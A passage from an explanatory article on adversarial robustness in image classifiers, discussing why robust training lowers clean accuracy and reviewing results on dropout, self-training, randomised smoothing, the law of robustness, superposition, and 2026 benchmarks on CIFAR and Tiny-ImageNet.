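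With no informative examples, both weights are 0. If $a$ has a variance of 1 and $b$ has a variance of 9, the average squared error on new inputs is 1. Suppose we add one correctly labelled example in which $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are one half for each feature. The error on new inputs is then $(a-b)/2$, and its average square is $(1+9)/4$, or 2.5. The example made the predictions worse even though its label was correct and the ideal weights of 1 and 0 would have fitted it perfectly. A second correctly labelled example in which $a$ and $b$ differed would fix this, because only the ideal weights would fit both examples.

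Altered training images can have a similar effect on a network, because the requirements they add are correct but the network has too little other data to learn how best to meet them. Raghunathan and others therefore recommended robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels additional unlabelled images for the robust network to learn from. Yang and colleagues tested a version without the additional images. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.1%, only slightly above the 83.5% for adversarial training, and its robust accuracy was two to four points lower.

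Techniques for reducing overfitting gave clearer improvements. Yang and colleagues combined several robust training methods with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The table shows the results for TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described earlier. Robust accuracy is measured against the ten-step attack, with perturbations of up to 0.031.

| Data | Dropout | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
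|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | No | 91.9% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | Yes | 94.1% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.6% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 86.4% | 49.0% |

Adding dropout raised accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples, so the networks without it had not reached an unavoidable limit. On SVHN, using dropout in both TRADES and ordinary training narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between them from 4.0 points to 2.6.

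More images also help randomised smoothing. Yang, Duan and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 networks against attacks measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. At a radius of 0.5, either adding images from a larger collection or first training the network on ImageNet raised certified accuracy from 70% to 74%. At a radius of 4, the added images raised it from 28% to 31%, and the ImageNet training raised it to 33%.

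### Whether larger networks would help

A network may also be too small to be both accurate and smooth. The law of robustness, a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, makes this precise for training data with some randomness in the labels. As *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem, if a network fits $n$ training examples more closely than the randomness in their labels justifies, it can be smooth only if it has at least on the order of $nd$ parameters. A network that doesn't have to be smooth can fit the examples with far fewer parameters.

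The product $nd$ is about 154 million for CIFAR-10 and 190 billion for ImageNet. A ResNet-18, a common network for CIFAR-10, has 11 million parameters. These figures for $nd$ are very rough as estimates of the required network size, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and neighbouring pixels are so similar that an image has fewer effective dimensions than input values. The theorem also assumes that the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution. A later version drops this assumption, but it only requires the network's steepness to grow like $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and therefore practically no restriction.

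Having enough parameters for a smooth fit doesn't guarantee robustness on new images. More and colleagues proved a lower bound on the difference between average robust loss on the whole data distribution and on the training set. They used squared error and Euclidean attacks:

$$\text{gap} \;\geq\; v - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the randomness in the labels, $R$ is the average squared error on clean training data, $L$ is the largest slope and $\rho$ is the attack budget. If the network fits its training data perfectly ($R = 0$), $v = 0.25$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the gap is at least 0.24. The gap arises because a smooth network that fits the training data stays nearly right when a training input is attacked slightly, but no network can predict the random part of new labels. CIFAR-10 labels contain little randomness, so this bound probably explains only a small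 part of the robustness that networks lose between training and test images.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, give another reason why size could matter. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features share directions in its internal activity. These features interfere slightly with one another, and an attacker can combine many small interferences into a large one. If a robust network has to keep its features more separate, it can represent fewer of them, which would lower clean accuracy at a given size.

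Gorton and Lewis's direct evidence comes from very small models that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Increasing superposition generally made these models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied real networks, ResNet-18s, by training sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal activity down into separate features. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks, as the theory predicts. But Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes the loss of accuracy.

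### The cost in 2026

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, September 2026) reports results for adversarial training on two standard networks, ResNet-18 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under an attack of 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. AutoAttack would probably give somewhat lower figures.

| Data and network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training at 8/255 | Points lost | Robust accuracy |
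|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 84.1% | 11.0 | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 95.4% | 86.4% | 9.0 | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 55.6% | 19.8 | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 78.4% | 60.2% | 18.1 | 23.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 51.5% | 8.9 | 36.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 69.8% | 59.8% | 10.0 | 39.6% |

The larger network was better on every measure, but its loss of clean accuracy was only slightly smaller on two data sets and slightly larger on the third. Using a larger network with the same training images doesn't remove the loss.

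Hou and Liu's own method seems to remove most of the loss of accuracy only when results from different settings of the network are combined. With a single set of parameters, their network reaches 93.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. But the network takes the attack strength as an additional input, and the two accuracies come from different values of that input, as the table for the ResNet-18 shows. A small extra component uses the input to rescale and shift the network's internal signals, and training covers attack strengths from 0 to 8/255.

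| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, fixed budget of 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial, varying budgets | 87.6% | 39.2% |
| Hou and Liu, input set to "no attack" | 93.9% | 11.7% |
| Hou and Liu, input set to 8/255 | 87.4% | 45.2% |

A defender wouldn't know when an attack was coming, so they would have to leave the input at 8/255, which gives 87.4% clean accuracy. That is still 3.3 points better than ordinary adversarial training, with slightly higher robust accuracy, so some of the usual loss of accuracy comes from the training method. The improvement didn't carry over fully to Tiny-ImageNet, where the WideResNet had only 21.8% robust accuracy with the input set to 8/255, compared with 39.6% for adversarial training at that budget.

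Much larger networks trained on far more images lose less accuracy. In 2024, Bartoldson and others trained a very large network on CIFAR-10 and millions of artificially generated images, reaching about 94% clean accuracy and 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best ordinary classifiers label about 98% or more of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so the loss was around four points. The unavoidable loss at that level of robustness, if there is any, can't be larger than that, so most of the 11 points that the ResNet-18 lost must come from its size, training data or training method.
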